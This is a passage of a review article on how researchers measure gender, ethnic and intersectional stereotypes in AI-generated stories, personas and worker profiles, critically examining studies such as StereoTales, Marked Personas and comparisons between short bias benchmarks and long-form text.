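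If all 45 worked in finance, the lift would still be only 11, because finance prompts are one-eleventh of the total. The ceiling is the number of values the fixed attribute can take, as long as the stories reveal the other trait equally often for each value. This ceiling is about 3 for gender and 2 for immigration status, so the cut-off of 2 is much harder to pass for some attributes than for others. The association between men and manual trades passes in only one of 23 models. When the researchers dropped the cut-off to compare languages, the same association appeared in all ten languages, with a lift of 1.7. Missing information can also inflate lifts. One model has a lift of 116.7 between children and asexuality, probably because its stories hardly ever give a child a sexual orientation.

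The published totals differ because the researchers ran the test in several ways. Pooling all languages gives 784 associations, and testing each language separately gives 1,469. The two lists share 673 entries, so together they contain 1,580 different associations. In a web article about the study, Le Jeune and colleagues list 2,106 associations for the separate languages, but many of these have lifts below 2, which suggests the list comes from the analysis without the cut-off. The article also gives a total of 723,392 stories, about 69,000 more than the design produces, with no explanation for the difference.

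### Which associations people find harmful

The researchers left the judgment of harm to 247 people in the United Kingdom, who rated how far each association "reinforces a harmful stereotype" on a scale from 1 to 5. About eight people rated each one. The researchers call an association harmful if the median rating is at least 4, which applies to 118 of the 784. Each model produces between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) of these, along with roughly 200 benign ones. These are some of the harmful ones:

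| Trait in the prompt | Trait the model added | Models, out of 23 | Lift | Mean harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Job in the arts | 23 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Low income | Basic education | 23 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| From South or Central America | Basic education | 14 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Job in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | 8.8 | 3.7 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Jewish | Job in business, finance or law | 9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
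| Woman | Administrative job | 3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Many of the most widely shared associations concern class, such as those between low income, little education and insecure work. Raters often thought these patterns were also common in real life, so an association called "harmful" here is not necessarily false. A model that almost always gives poor characters little education leaves out the many poor people who have more, even though any one such story is realistic.

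With so few raters per item, some of the labels are strange. The association between city life and having no children got a mean rating of 4.3, while the one between being a child and being homeless got 1.6. This noise also affects the counts for individual models, so small differences between them mean little. The models also share fewer harmful associations than the preprint's main text suggests. The main text reports that 25% of them appear in at least half of the models, but an appendix reports 20%. The published list supports the lower figure, with 24 of 118, and more than a quarter of the associations listed appear in only one model.

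All 23 models also rated the associations themselves. Their average ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.64 and were only 0.11 points lower overall. The human averages are noisy, so even a perfect judge could not have reached a correlation of 1. Compared with people, the models underrated harm for attributes such as age, religion, education and income by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and overrated it for gender by 0.12. Le Jeune and colleagues call the first group a blind spot, which is a strong term for gaps this small on a five-point scale. More importantly, every model produced associations that it rated as harmful when asked.

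### What changes with the language

The language of the prompt strongly affects who appears in the stories. Among stories that reveal where the protagonist comes from, 83.6% of those in Hindi have a South Asian protagonist. In French, 31.1% of protagonists are European and 24.1% are North African. In English, 37.4% are Latin American and only 33.3% are North American. The English figures may overstate the share of Latin Americans because they leave out stories in which the origin is unknown. Writers are more likely to mention that someone comes from Guatemala than that they come from the country where the story takes place, so the count may miss many North Americans.

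Harmful associations appear in fewer languages than benign ones. About half of the harmful associations a model produces appear in only one or two of the ten languages. The association between rural life and illiteracy appears almost only in languages spoken in developing countries, while the one between poverty and disability appears in all ten. French, Italian and Dutch have the most similar sets of harmful associations. Dutch belongs to a different language family from the other two, so shared culture seems a better explanation than shared grammar or vocabulary.

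The biases that Le Jeune and colleagues found clearly vary by language, but their most direct test gives only modest support to their conclusion that models are "cultural chameleons" that take on the prejudices of each language community. Before running the test, they listed minorities for each language and predicted more harmful associations about a group in the languages where it is a minority. Of the 26 predictions with enough data to test, seven held, including those for Latin Americans in English and for sub-Saharan Africans in French and Italian. Four showed a significant difference in the opposite direction, and the other 15 showed no clear difference.

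### Invented workers and the real workforce

StereoTales compares a model's stories with each other, so it cannot show whether a group appears too often. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests this by fixing the occupation and using US labor statistics as the baseline. The researchers asked models for profiles of workers in 41 occupations "in the United States", with fields for name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. That adds up to about 1.27 million profiles, although the researchers report more than 1.5 million.

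These are the gaps between the models' workers and real ones, in percentage points:

| Group | Average over occupations | Estimate for a typical occupation |
|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32 |
| Black | −9 | −11 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9 |
| Asian | +12 | +3 |

The second column is a regression estimate of the gap in an occupation where the group's share of the workforce is at its median. For Asian workers, this estimate is much smaller than the average gap because a few occupations with very large gaps, such as 87 points for biologists in Mistral's profiles, raise the average. The drop for Black workers is the largest in relative terms because their share was much smaller to begin with. They are almost absent from the profiles for many occupations and still appear in a handful, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

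The reported gap for White workers is probably too large. US labor statistics also count Hispanic people in a racial group, most often White, so the official shares add up to more than 100%. The models almost always chose a single label. This mismatch would explain why the four average gaps sum to −11 instead of roughly zero. If all 11 points come from White Hispanic workers whom the models labelled only Hispanic, the true gap is closer to 20 points. The same overlap casts doubt on the reported "near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity". The researchers infer from the statistics that about 33% of cooks have more than one racial label, but most of these cooks are probably counted as both Hispanic and White, which is not what people usually mean by mixed race.

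Within an occupation, the models tend to repeat one kind of person, which the title calls the "modal worker." In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek and Mistral has the same gender, as do 99% of GPT-4's. Gemini's profiles vary more and are about as racially diverse overall as the real workforce, yet 99.9% of its housekeepers are Hispanic. The repeated gender usually matches the real majority, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model it is the opposite, and in 20 of those 27 the model makes women the majority. All four models make most chefs women, although women are 23% of real chefs. In Gemini's profiles, 78% of engineers are women, compared with 15% in the workforce.

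A user who asks a model to invent one engineer may welcome a woman, but someone who generates a thousand engineer personas to test a product would get a badly distorted picture of the profession if either gender dominated.

### Asking for balance, with and without explanations

A prompt can also ask for a particular demographic mix. Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*. For each of 25 occupational groups, they asked for 24 stories about different professionals, each with an ethnicity and a gender. Their target was 25% for each of four ethnic groups, with equal numbers of women and men in each.

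All three models over-represented Asian and Pacific Islander characters relative to this target, especially in science, healthcare and management, and consistently under-represented African and Hispanic characters. In a small follow-up, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 24 stories about architects and engineers, in which 10 of the characters were Asian or Pacific Islander and three were Hispanic. The Asian category is broad enough to include people from the Middle East, and the prompt did not mention the United States. One batch of food stories featured a Greek cheesemaker, a Mexican baker and a Japanese sushi chef. If the stories were set across the whole world, where most people live in Asia, 25% is a low target for Asian and Pacific Islander characters.

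The researchers then showed each model its own distribution and asked why it looked that way. Claude suggested that its training data contained more stories with White or Asian managers. Llama wrote that it might have been trying to correct a historical imbalance. GPT-4 Turbo once replied that it could not see the responses, but still offered possible reasons. Models generate such explanations after the fact, and these explanations are not evidence of what caused the stories.

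The last step was to ask for the stories again, with a request for balance and the model's explanation in the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also ran a prompt that requested balance without any explanation. This is the share of occupational groups for which a model wrote exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | Original prompt | Balance requested | Balance and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
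| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

Explanations went with better gender balance only for Claude. For GPT-4 Turbo, they left more women than men in 68% of the groups.

The results were better for combinations of ethnicity and gender. With eight combined groups, the target for each is 12.5%. When prompted only for balance, Claude produced groups at 0.5 to 1.8 times that target, and with explanations the range narrowed to 0.7 to 1.3 times. Llama improved by a similar amount, but GPT-4 Turbo still had one group at 1.8 times the target.

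The explanations may not have caused the improvement, because the final prompt also includes an instruction to balance genders "within each ethnicity". The comparison prompt lacks that phrase, which describes exactly what the combined measure scores. A fourth prompt with the phrase but no explanation would have separated the two effects.

The wording of such instructions matters in StereoTales too. On a separate set of prompts, asking for "fairness and objectivity" had no measurable effect, but telling the models not to rely on stereotypes cut the number of associations from 393 to 327. Harmful associations fell from 94 to 81, though after correction for multiple tests, that drop could be due to chance.

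### Animals with no stated gender

Models could avoid the problem of whom to portray by not specifying gender. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) tested whether they do so with talking animals, for which English allows "it". Six models continued an opening line, such as one in which a bear says it must go to the river. The researchers varied the animal, the destination and the temperature, collected 23,800 stories, and sorted them by the pronouns used for the animal.

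The animal was masculine in 40.6% of the stories and feminine in 2.2%. Another 38.2% used neutral pronouns, mostly "it", and 19% used no pronoun. More than half of the feminine animals were cats. In an earlier survey, 1,327 people completed nearly the same line, and 39.9% of their animals were masculine and 13.4% feminine. The respondents were self-selected readers of a data-journalism site, so they are a rough baseline for human writers.

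Compared with the people surveyed, the models had a share of stories with no gendered animal about 11 percentage points higher and a share with a feminine animal about 11 points lower, while the masculine share barely changed. If neutral wording had replaced both genders proportionally, about a quarter of the gendered animals would be feminine, as in the survey, but only one in twenty were. Finkley and colleagues argue that a preference for neutrality can contribute to the erasure of marginalized groups, and these totals are consistent with that argument.

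The individual models fit it less well. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals masculine, so at most 34.8% were neutral, yet no model made more than 3.8% of its animals feminine. Feminine animals are therefore rare whether or not a model is mostly neutral. Models seem to have a masculine default for animals alongside the neutral wording, and making a model less neutral might just produce more masculine animals.

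### More minority characters than in 2023

The 2023 stories that Shieh and colleagues collected over-represent White characters and under-represent every other racial group. The occupational profiles have too few White workers and too many Hispanic and Asian ones, and the batches of 24 stories also over-represent Asian characters. This difference does not by itself show that newer models have overcorrected.

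GPT-4 complicates this conclusion because it appears in both sets of results. It was one of the 2023 models, yet in the occupational profiles its White share is about 24 percentage points below the workforce figure in a typical occupation. The versions of GPT-4 may differ, but the methods also differ. Van der Linden and colleagues and Dimgba and colleagues asked for ethnicity in their prompts, while the 2023 prompts did not include that request. The request alone could lead a model to diversify its characters, and these audits cannot separate that effect from a change in the models. Running the 2023 prompts on current models and counting the names would separate the two.

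Stereotyped pairings appear in both the 2023 models and the later audits. The 2023 models wrote many characters named Maria, nearly all of whom needed help. In the later audits, models overrepresented Hispanic workers, who included almost every housekeeper, and Asian workers, especially in scientific and professional jobs. A higher count for a group can therefore come from repeating a stereotype about it, so the count is little evidence of how fairly the model treats that group.

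### Pairs of traits and true intersections

Testing for an interaction requires at least three variables: two identities and an outcome, such as a job. Most of these audits examine only two variables at a time. Finkley and colleagues consider only gender, across different animals. Van der Linden and colleagues compare occupation with race and gender separately. They could not check groups such as Black women because the labor statistics they used do not report figures for those groups.

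That obstacle affects only the comparison with real workers. The profiles record both race and gender, so the researchers could still have tested whether the two interact in the models' output. The test would not work for many occupations, though, because gender cannot vary with race if every profile for a job is of a woman. If a model makes nearly all housekeepers Hispanic and nearly all of them women, almost all its housekeepers will be Latina even if race and gender do not interact.

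Dimgba and colleagues come closest, because they count combined groups such as Hispanic women. But their ratio does not separate an interaction between race and gender from the effect of either one alone. If 40% of characters were Asian and half of those were women, Asian women would make up 20% of all characters. That is 1.6 times the 12.5% target, only because the model writes many Asian characters.

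StereoTales tests only pairs of attributes, and its results for Christian characters illustrate what pairs can miss. In the seven languages whose speakers are mostly Christian, the models produced more harmful associations about Christians than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, the opposite of the prediction. Most of these associations concern poor education and illiteracy and have little to do with religion. Among Christian characters in the English stories, 46% are Latin American, 47.5% are immigrants and 78% have a low income. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that "Christian" is standing in for a working-class Latin American immigrant. If they are right, the test has recorded a stereotype about a combination of traits as one about religion. Each story comes with a profile of up to 19 attributes, so their data could help test this explanation by comparing Latin American Christians with other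 Christians and with other Latin Americans. They leave that comparison to future work.

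## Experiments that vary the identity named in the prompt

To check whether Latin American Christians differ from other Christians and from other Latin Americans, a researcher needs many stories about each group, and naming the identity in the prompt guarantees them. If the prompts differ only in the identity words, any systematic difference between the texts must come from those words.

### The interaction test

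Suppose a model completes the sentence "The ... works as a" 1,000 times with each of four descriptions in the blank, and we count how often the job is "cleaner". The figures are invented.

| Description | Share who are cleaners | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| Woman | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Hispanic man | 18.2% | 2 to 9 |
| Hispanic woman | 50% | 1 to 1 |

The usual tool for a yes-or-no outcome like this is logistic regression. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

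log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × woman + γ × Hispanic + δ × woman × Hispanic

Here "woman" and "Hispanic" equal 1 if the word is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, so the interaction term δ affects only prompts that contain both words. In the example, "woman" triples the odds and "Hispanic" doubles them. Without an interaction, the odds for a Hispanic woman would be 1/9 × 3 × 2 = 2/3, a share of 40%. The actual odds are 1.5 times as high, so δ is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

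Adding the gaps in percentage points would instead predict a share of 33%, so here too the result depends on the scale.

Interactions are also harder to measure than single gaps, because errors in all four shares add to the uncertainty. With 1,000 completions per description, the 95% range for the ratio of 1.5 is about 1.1 to 2.1. With 100 completions, it is about 0.5 to 4.2, which includes 1, the value for no interaction.

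### The jobs GPT-2 gives to men and women

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) ran this test on the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was then the most downloaded text generator on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI did not post-train GPT-2 to be an assistant, so its outputs reflect pretraining and the sampling settings.

The model completed "The [identity] works as a ..." 7,000 times for each of 28 descriptions. These were "man" and "woman", alone or with an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political leaning. Another 200,000 completions began with a first name, which brought the total to 396,000. The researchers extracted the job titles with software, dropped rare jobs, and fitted a separate regression for each remaining job in each category, 262 in all:

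| Category | Regressions | "Woman" significant | Each interaction significant | Fit added by "woman" | Fit added by interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 55 | 71% | 16–38% | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Religion | 64 | 61% | 19–33% | 3.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Sexuality | 72 | 61% | 26–35% | 3.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Politics | 71 | 59% | 24–30% | 3.5 points | 0.5 points |

The last two columns show the increase in pseudo-R², a measure of how much better the regression fits than one with no predictors. On average, 28% of the interaction terms were significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance, so for many jobs the combined effect differed from what the separate effects would predict. But the interactions improved the fit only about an eighth as much as gender did. Kirk and colleagues call them "highly relevant", which describes their frequency better than their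 size. With 7,000 completions per description, even a small interaction can be statistically significant.

The researchers also compared the jobs in GPT-2's output with US labor data from 2019. Jobs ranked by their share of women fell in much the same order in the output as in the real workforce, but the output understated how unevenly men and women are spread across jobs. It overstated women's share by 8.7 percentage points on average in jobs where fewer than a quarter of real workers are women, and understated it by 6.5 points in jobs where more than three-quarters are.

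However, GPT-2 concentrated each gender in too few jobs. The five most common jobs accounted for 41% of the women it described, compared with 17% in reality, so the model exaggerated the concentration by a factor of about 2.4. For men, the figures were 24% and 14%, a factor of about 1.7. Some of the excess involved specific combinations of race and gender. "Prostitute" was among the five most common jobs for Black women, at 5%, but not for Asian, Hispanic or White women. The labor data don't cover that job, so they provide no baseline for it.

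### Finding the words that set a group apart

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write whole descriptions of people, which reveal more about how a model portrays someone than a job title does. They used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." They combined five racial or ethnic groups with three genders and collected 90 descriptions, or personas, of each combination from each model, for a total of 2,700.

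The next step in their method, Marked Personas, is to find the words that distinguish a marked group from an unmarked one, for which they used White people and men. Simply comparing frequencies gives rare words too much weight, since a word that occurs twice in one set of texts and never in the other has an infinite ratio. Weighted log-odds avoids this by adding counts from a background collection, in this case the other personas. If a word occurs *y* times among the *n* words of a set, and α times among the *A* words of the background, its adjusted odds in that set are

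(*y* + α) ÷ (*n* + *A* − *y* − α)

The score is the difference between the logarithms of these odds in the two sets, divided by its approximate standard error, √(1/(*y*₁ + α) + 1/(*y*₂ + α)). A score above 1.96 counts as significant.

For example, suppose "petite" occurs 40 times in 10,000 words about Asian women, 5 times in 10,000 words about White people and 10 times in 10,000 background words. The raw odds ratio is 8, the adjusted ratio is 3.3, and the score is 4.1, so the word passes easily. A word with counts of 2, 0 and 1 in the same three sets of text has a similar adjusted ratio of 3, but it fails because its score is only 0.95.

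For a combined group, a word has to pass two comparisons. The words for Asian women, for instance, must distinguish them both from all White personas and from all personas of men. These are some of the words that passed:

| Group | Distinguishing words |
|---|---|
| Black women | strength, resilience, beautiful, braids, crown |
| Asian women | petite, delicate, almond-shaped, silky |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, flowing, covered |
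| Latina women | vibrant, curvaceous, rhythm, indigenous |

Cheng and colleagues connect these words to familiar tropes, such as the Strong Black Woman who endures any hardship, the exotic and submissive Asian woman, and tropicalism, which reduces Latin Americans to brown skin, bright colors and rhythmic music. The patterns also appeared in short stories, where words such as "determined" and "dreams" distinguished marked groups, especially women of color.

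A word can pass both comparisons without an interaction. "Petite" is also on the lists for Asian people as a whole and for women as a whole, so the models might tend to use it for Asian people and, separately, for women. Or they might use it almost only for Asian women, whose personas would then put it on both of the broader lists. "Curvaceous" and "rhythm" are better candidates for an interaction because they are among the top words for Latina women but not for Latino people or women in general, though they may have only narrowly missed those lists. Marked Personas does not compare each word's rate in all four groups, which would be needed to settle the question.

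### Why positive words can stereotype

Hardly any of these words are insults. On a standard sentiment tool's scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering words can still do harm if they confine a group to one role. For instance, they argue that constant praise for Black women's resilience treats the hardship these women face as normal, and they cite research linking the Strong Black Woman ideal to psychological distress.

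They also point out that people usually mention what is noteworthy. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" is a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Someone who remarks that a woman is independent implies that women usually aren't, so an attempt to counter a stereotype may repeat it.

The argument is more convincing for some words than for others. Anyone describing a Black woman's appearance may mention her braids, just as the White personas include "blonde" and "freckles". The argument is stronger for "resilience", because nothing in the prompt suggests a hardship to overcome. No readers took part in the study, so the harm is inferred from other research.

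The comparison with human writing also has weaknesses. The human responses came from an earlier study, in which Americans recruited online answered the same kind of prompt as themselves or as an imagined Black or White person. Cheng and colleagues counted words from lists of stereotypical attributes and found more of them in the models' personas. But the list for Black people includes "tall" and "athletic", and GPT-3.5 used words from that list more often for White personas than for Black ones. The human writers used a wider range of the listed words, while the models avoided negative ones such as "criminal" and "lazy". The comparison covers only race, so it provides no evidence about combinations of identities.

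### Groups described as more alike

A model can also stereotype a group by portraying its members as too similar. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations*, asked GPT-3.5 for 30-word texts about men and women from four American racial or ethnic groups. They collected 500 texts about each of these eight groups in each of 13 formats, from biographies to horror stories, for a total of 52,000. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the texts about each group were to one another.

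Texts about African Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans were, by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more similar to one another than texts about men. If a model mentions race more often when writing about marked groups, the repeated label alone could account for some of the similarity.

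This study did test for an interaction. The gender gap was 0.12 standard deviations among Hispanic Americans, about 0.01 among African and Asian Americans, and practically zero among White Americans. Texts about Hispanic women were therefore about 0.12 standard deviations more alike than the separate effects of race and gender predict. This excess is modest, and it is less certain than the reported p-values imply, because Lee and colleagues treated 13 million pairs of texts as independent observations even though each text appears in 499 pairs. The differences between racial groups are better supported, because they held under six other measures of similarity.

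### Newer studies with missing comparisons

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use prompts that name more than one trait but do not show whether the traits interact. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, examined sociodemographic persona prompting, in which a model answers as a member of a stated group. They applied Marked Personas to five open models and the same 15 combinations of race and gender. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most distinguishing words and the least variety. The data include all the groups needed to test for an interaction, but the researchers compared races and genders separately.

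Other studies lack a group that the test requires. For *Neutral Is Not Unbiased*, Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni (2025) wrote 100 scenarios in which two people with gender-neutral names share a task, such as running a hairdressing salon. In a second version they made one person a woman and the other a man, and in a third they also made the woman younger and the man older. Five models answered questions about each version, such as which actors should play the two people.

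Two reviewers scored the answers to 20 scenarios for bias on a five-point scale. Gender cues raised the average score by 0.10 for one reviewer and 0.13 for the other. Gender and age cues together raised it by 0.14 and 0.30, respectively. No version stated ages without genders, so the further increase could be due to age alone. The reviewers agreed on the direction of a change only 55% of the time.

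Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni's count of positive adjectives does not support their conclusion that combined identities intensify bias. Averaged over the five models, the woman's count was 1.08 in both the neutral version and the version with both cues, while the man's went from 1.21 to 1.20.

Dolunay and Arpalıklı (2026), in *Who is feared and who is protected?*, collected 900 short texts in five languages from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra. Each prompt described an "adult woman migrant" or an "adult man migrant" in one of 18 situations. None of the seven main comparisons showed a clear gender difference, although some could have missed gaps of up to 20 percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, words about threat or suspicion appeared in 36.0% of the texts about men and 26.9% of those about women. Every text was about a migrant, so the study cannot show whether being a migrant widens that gap.

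For *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) had four chatbots complete two story openings for 12 names that suggest different South African communities. Characters with Black African names often lived in poor areas and dreamed of escaping them, while men with Afrikaner names had university places and detailed plans. Women had rich inner lives but fewer plans. In the stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing.

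The last pattern could be an interaction, but the study cannot establish one because it has only one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot (96 in all), and its names include Afrikaner men but no clearly Afrikaner women. McKenna and Tshuma describe the study as exploratory.

### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, varied the listener instead of the character. They asked 16 models for a bedtime story for a daughter or a son. They also varied the family's country of origin across 35 countries and the narrator across 12 roles, from mother to family doctor. They then counted words from published dictionaries in the 62,873 stories that remained after filtering. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency, such as achievement, and 6.7% fewer about communion, meaning warmth and relationships, than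 stories for daughters.

Agency words were more frequent in stories for sons for all 35 countries, but the size of the difference varied. It was 0.4% when the family came from the Philippines and 16% when it came from Iran. The researchers didn't test whether the differences between countries exceed chance. Judging by the margin of error for the whole sample, an estimate for one country should be accurate to about 4 percentage points, so the range looks too wide to be noise. If the variation is real, it is an interaction between gender and country that changes only the size of the gender effect.

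In a formal interaction test, the narrator's gender had little influence on the gaps in agency and communion. The clearest interaction was for words about sociability, which were 11% less frequent in stories for sons than for daughters when a woman told the story and 18% less frequent when a man did.

These are differences in vocabulary, which may not match what readers notice. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their ratings of communion correlated with the word counts at 0.67. For agency, the correlation was 0.25, which was within the margin of error of zero.

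### Stricter tests on ratings and survey answers

The most careful recent tests for interactions use ratings instead of free text. Rahul and colleagues had 13 open models rate 10,000 invented Indian people on traits such as anxiety and empathy, then tested 738 pairs of identities. The common criterion, which flags a pair if the combination is further from the average than either identity alone, flagged 7.1% of the pairs. An additive test flagged 3.0%, and both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs per model.

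The researchers also used the four-prompt design from the cleaner example, changing just two labels within otherwise identical descriptions. Gender identity and sexual orientation interacted in all 13 models, and caste and class interacted in 12. However, the direction of the interactions depended on how the researchers worded the prompt, so these results provide little evidence about which combinations models treat worse.

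Two other studies point to similarly limited interactions. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested combined identity cues in five models and found six interactions in one, five in another, one in a third and none in the other two. According to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), survey answers from real American subgroups are close to the sum of each trait's effects, while models simulating these people take only one or two of their traits into account. If a model ignored gender once the prompt mentioned race, that would also be an interaction, but the combined effect would be smaller than the sum of the separate effects of race and gender.

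### When the named identity becomes the topic

Every study that names an identity in its prompts is open to the same objection. People usually mention a detail because it matters, so a model may respond to "a Hispanic woman" as if the prompt had asked for a text about being Hispanic. Some prompts encourage this, such as the bedtime prompt, which says that the family "descends from a rich culture" in the stated country. Shieh and colleagues observe that most earlier research on generated text had named identities explicitly.

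Lutz and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for the objection. Across all their prompts, which were in English, 10.5% of self-descriptions by Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When a prompt told OLMo-2-32B, an open model, to think of a person explicitly labelled Hispanic, 98.8% of the descriptions were not in English. When the prompt replaced the label with a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia", all of them were in English. An interview format in which the persona stated their own race also eliminated the effect in that model.

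The other studies contain similar signs. GPT-2 assigned the job of monk to 4% of Buddhist men, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that each Buddhist center in the United States would need more than 70 monks to match that share. First names had less effect than explicit labels on the jobs GPT-2 assigned. In the study of migrants, 29 of the 50 texts about a ticket dispute explicitly denied that the migrant was a threat, though nobody had suggested it.

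A name can't simply replace a label, though, because the model may not associate it with the intended identity. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname was meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. If a model produces fewer stereotypes when given a name, this may partly be because it associated the name with a different identity.

Naming an ethnicity also does not explain the results by itself, since the prompts name White identities too. In GPT-2's completions, the interaction between "woman" and "White" was significant for 16% of jobs, compared with 29% for "Asian", 36% for "Black" and 38% for "Hispanic". These figures would be similar if every ethnic label had the same effect. The personas show the same asymmetry, in that "culture" and "heritage" distinguish several marked groups, while GPT-3.5's White personas stand out for everyday words such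 as "good".

People also name identities in their requests, and a user who asks for a story about a Latina woman will get one that uses the word "vibrant", whatever triggered that word.

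## Studies that test the measurements

An audit's result depends on its instruments, such as a benchmark score, a list of names or a set of census figures. Several studies have tested these instruments, mostly on single traits. Audits of combined identities use the same instruments, usually with less data.

### Do short benchmarks predict long text?

Stories are expensive to collect and label, so developers mostly test for bias with short questions. Google and Anthropic have used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, and described a lower score as an improvement. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar short benchmark predicts what models write at length.

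Their benchmark gives a model openings such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine next words. It covers 40 jobs, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. For their long-text tests, which they call RUTEd evaluations (for "realistic use and tangible effects"), they asked for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do one of these jobs, profiles of imaginary users of an AI product, and short passages for people learning English. They classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

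The researchers calculated three scores for each task. If *m* and *f* are the male and female shares for a job, neutrality is the average of |*m* − *f*| over all jobs, and skew is the average of *m* − *f*. The stereotype score is the average of *s* − *a*, where *s* is the share with the gender that dominates the job in reality and *a* is the share with the other gender. Some imaginary models show how much the scores can disagree:

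| Imaginary model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the job's majority gender | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the majority gender 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Makes everyone a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues treat the lowest score as the least biased, even when it is negative, so a model that portrays everyone as a woman would rank as the least biased on skew.

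They then ranked seven real models by each score and compared the benchmark's ranking with the ranking from each long task. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse:

| Long task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In nine comparisons, the model that looked least biased on the benchmark was never the least biased on the matching long-text score, while a model picked at random would have been the least biased about once.

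Seven models are too few to show that the benchmark is useless. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderately good benchmark could easily have failed this test. Lum and colleagues appropriately conclude only that there is not yet evidence to justify using such benchmarks as proxies. Unstable scores cannot predict much, and Lum and colleagues also found that rewording the benchmark changed its scores more than rewording the long prompts changed theirs.

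Results on one long task did not predict results on another either. Across nine models, the average rank correlations between these tasks ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. This matters for story audits too, because a model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on user profiles.

### The same scenarios as questions and as stories

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes a closer comparison by turning BBQ's scenarios into stories, in English and Korean. In one scenario, a man and a woman drop out of graduate school. In the multiple-choice version, the question is which of them wanted a different career, and the right answer is "unknown". The story version adds that "one" left to marry and adopt children while "the other" had a job opportunity, and the model continues the story. GPT-4 then reads the story and identifies which reason the model gave to the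 man and which to the woman.

Each scenario runs twice, with the man and the woman in swapped order. This separates stereotyping from a habit of making "one" the person mentioned first. The bias score is roughly the share of stereotyped results minus the share that reverse the stereotype. All ten models had positive scores on the stories, from 0.10 to 0.18 in English and from 0.13 to 0.25 in Korean. These are four of them, with higher numbers meaning more bias:

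| Model | Questions, English | Stories, English | Questions, Korean | Stories, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

GPT-4o looks far less biased than GPT-3.5 on the questions but more biased on the stories. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the published scores on the two tests is −0.03 in English and −0.72 in Korean, so in Korean, models that score as more biased on one test tend to score as less biased on the other. Using regressions, Jin and colleagues also found no relationship in English and a negative one in Korean, though the Korean result is only just significant (p = 0.048).

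A likely reason is that newer models have learned to choose "unknown". GPT-4o chose it for 98% of the English questions where "unknown" was the correct answer. But when the passage contained the answer, GPT-4o was right only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-3.5, which suggests that it picks "unknown" too readily. Story prompts don't offer "unknown" as an option. The model can still leave the question open in its story, but GPT-4o did so in both versions of only 12% of the English scenarios.

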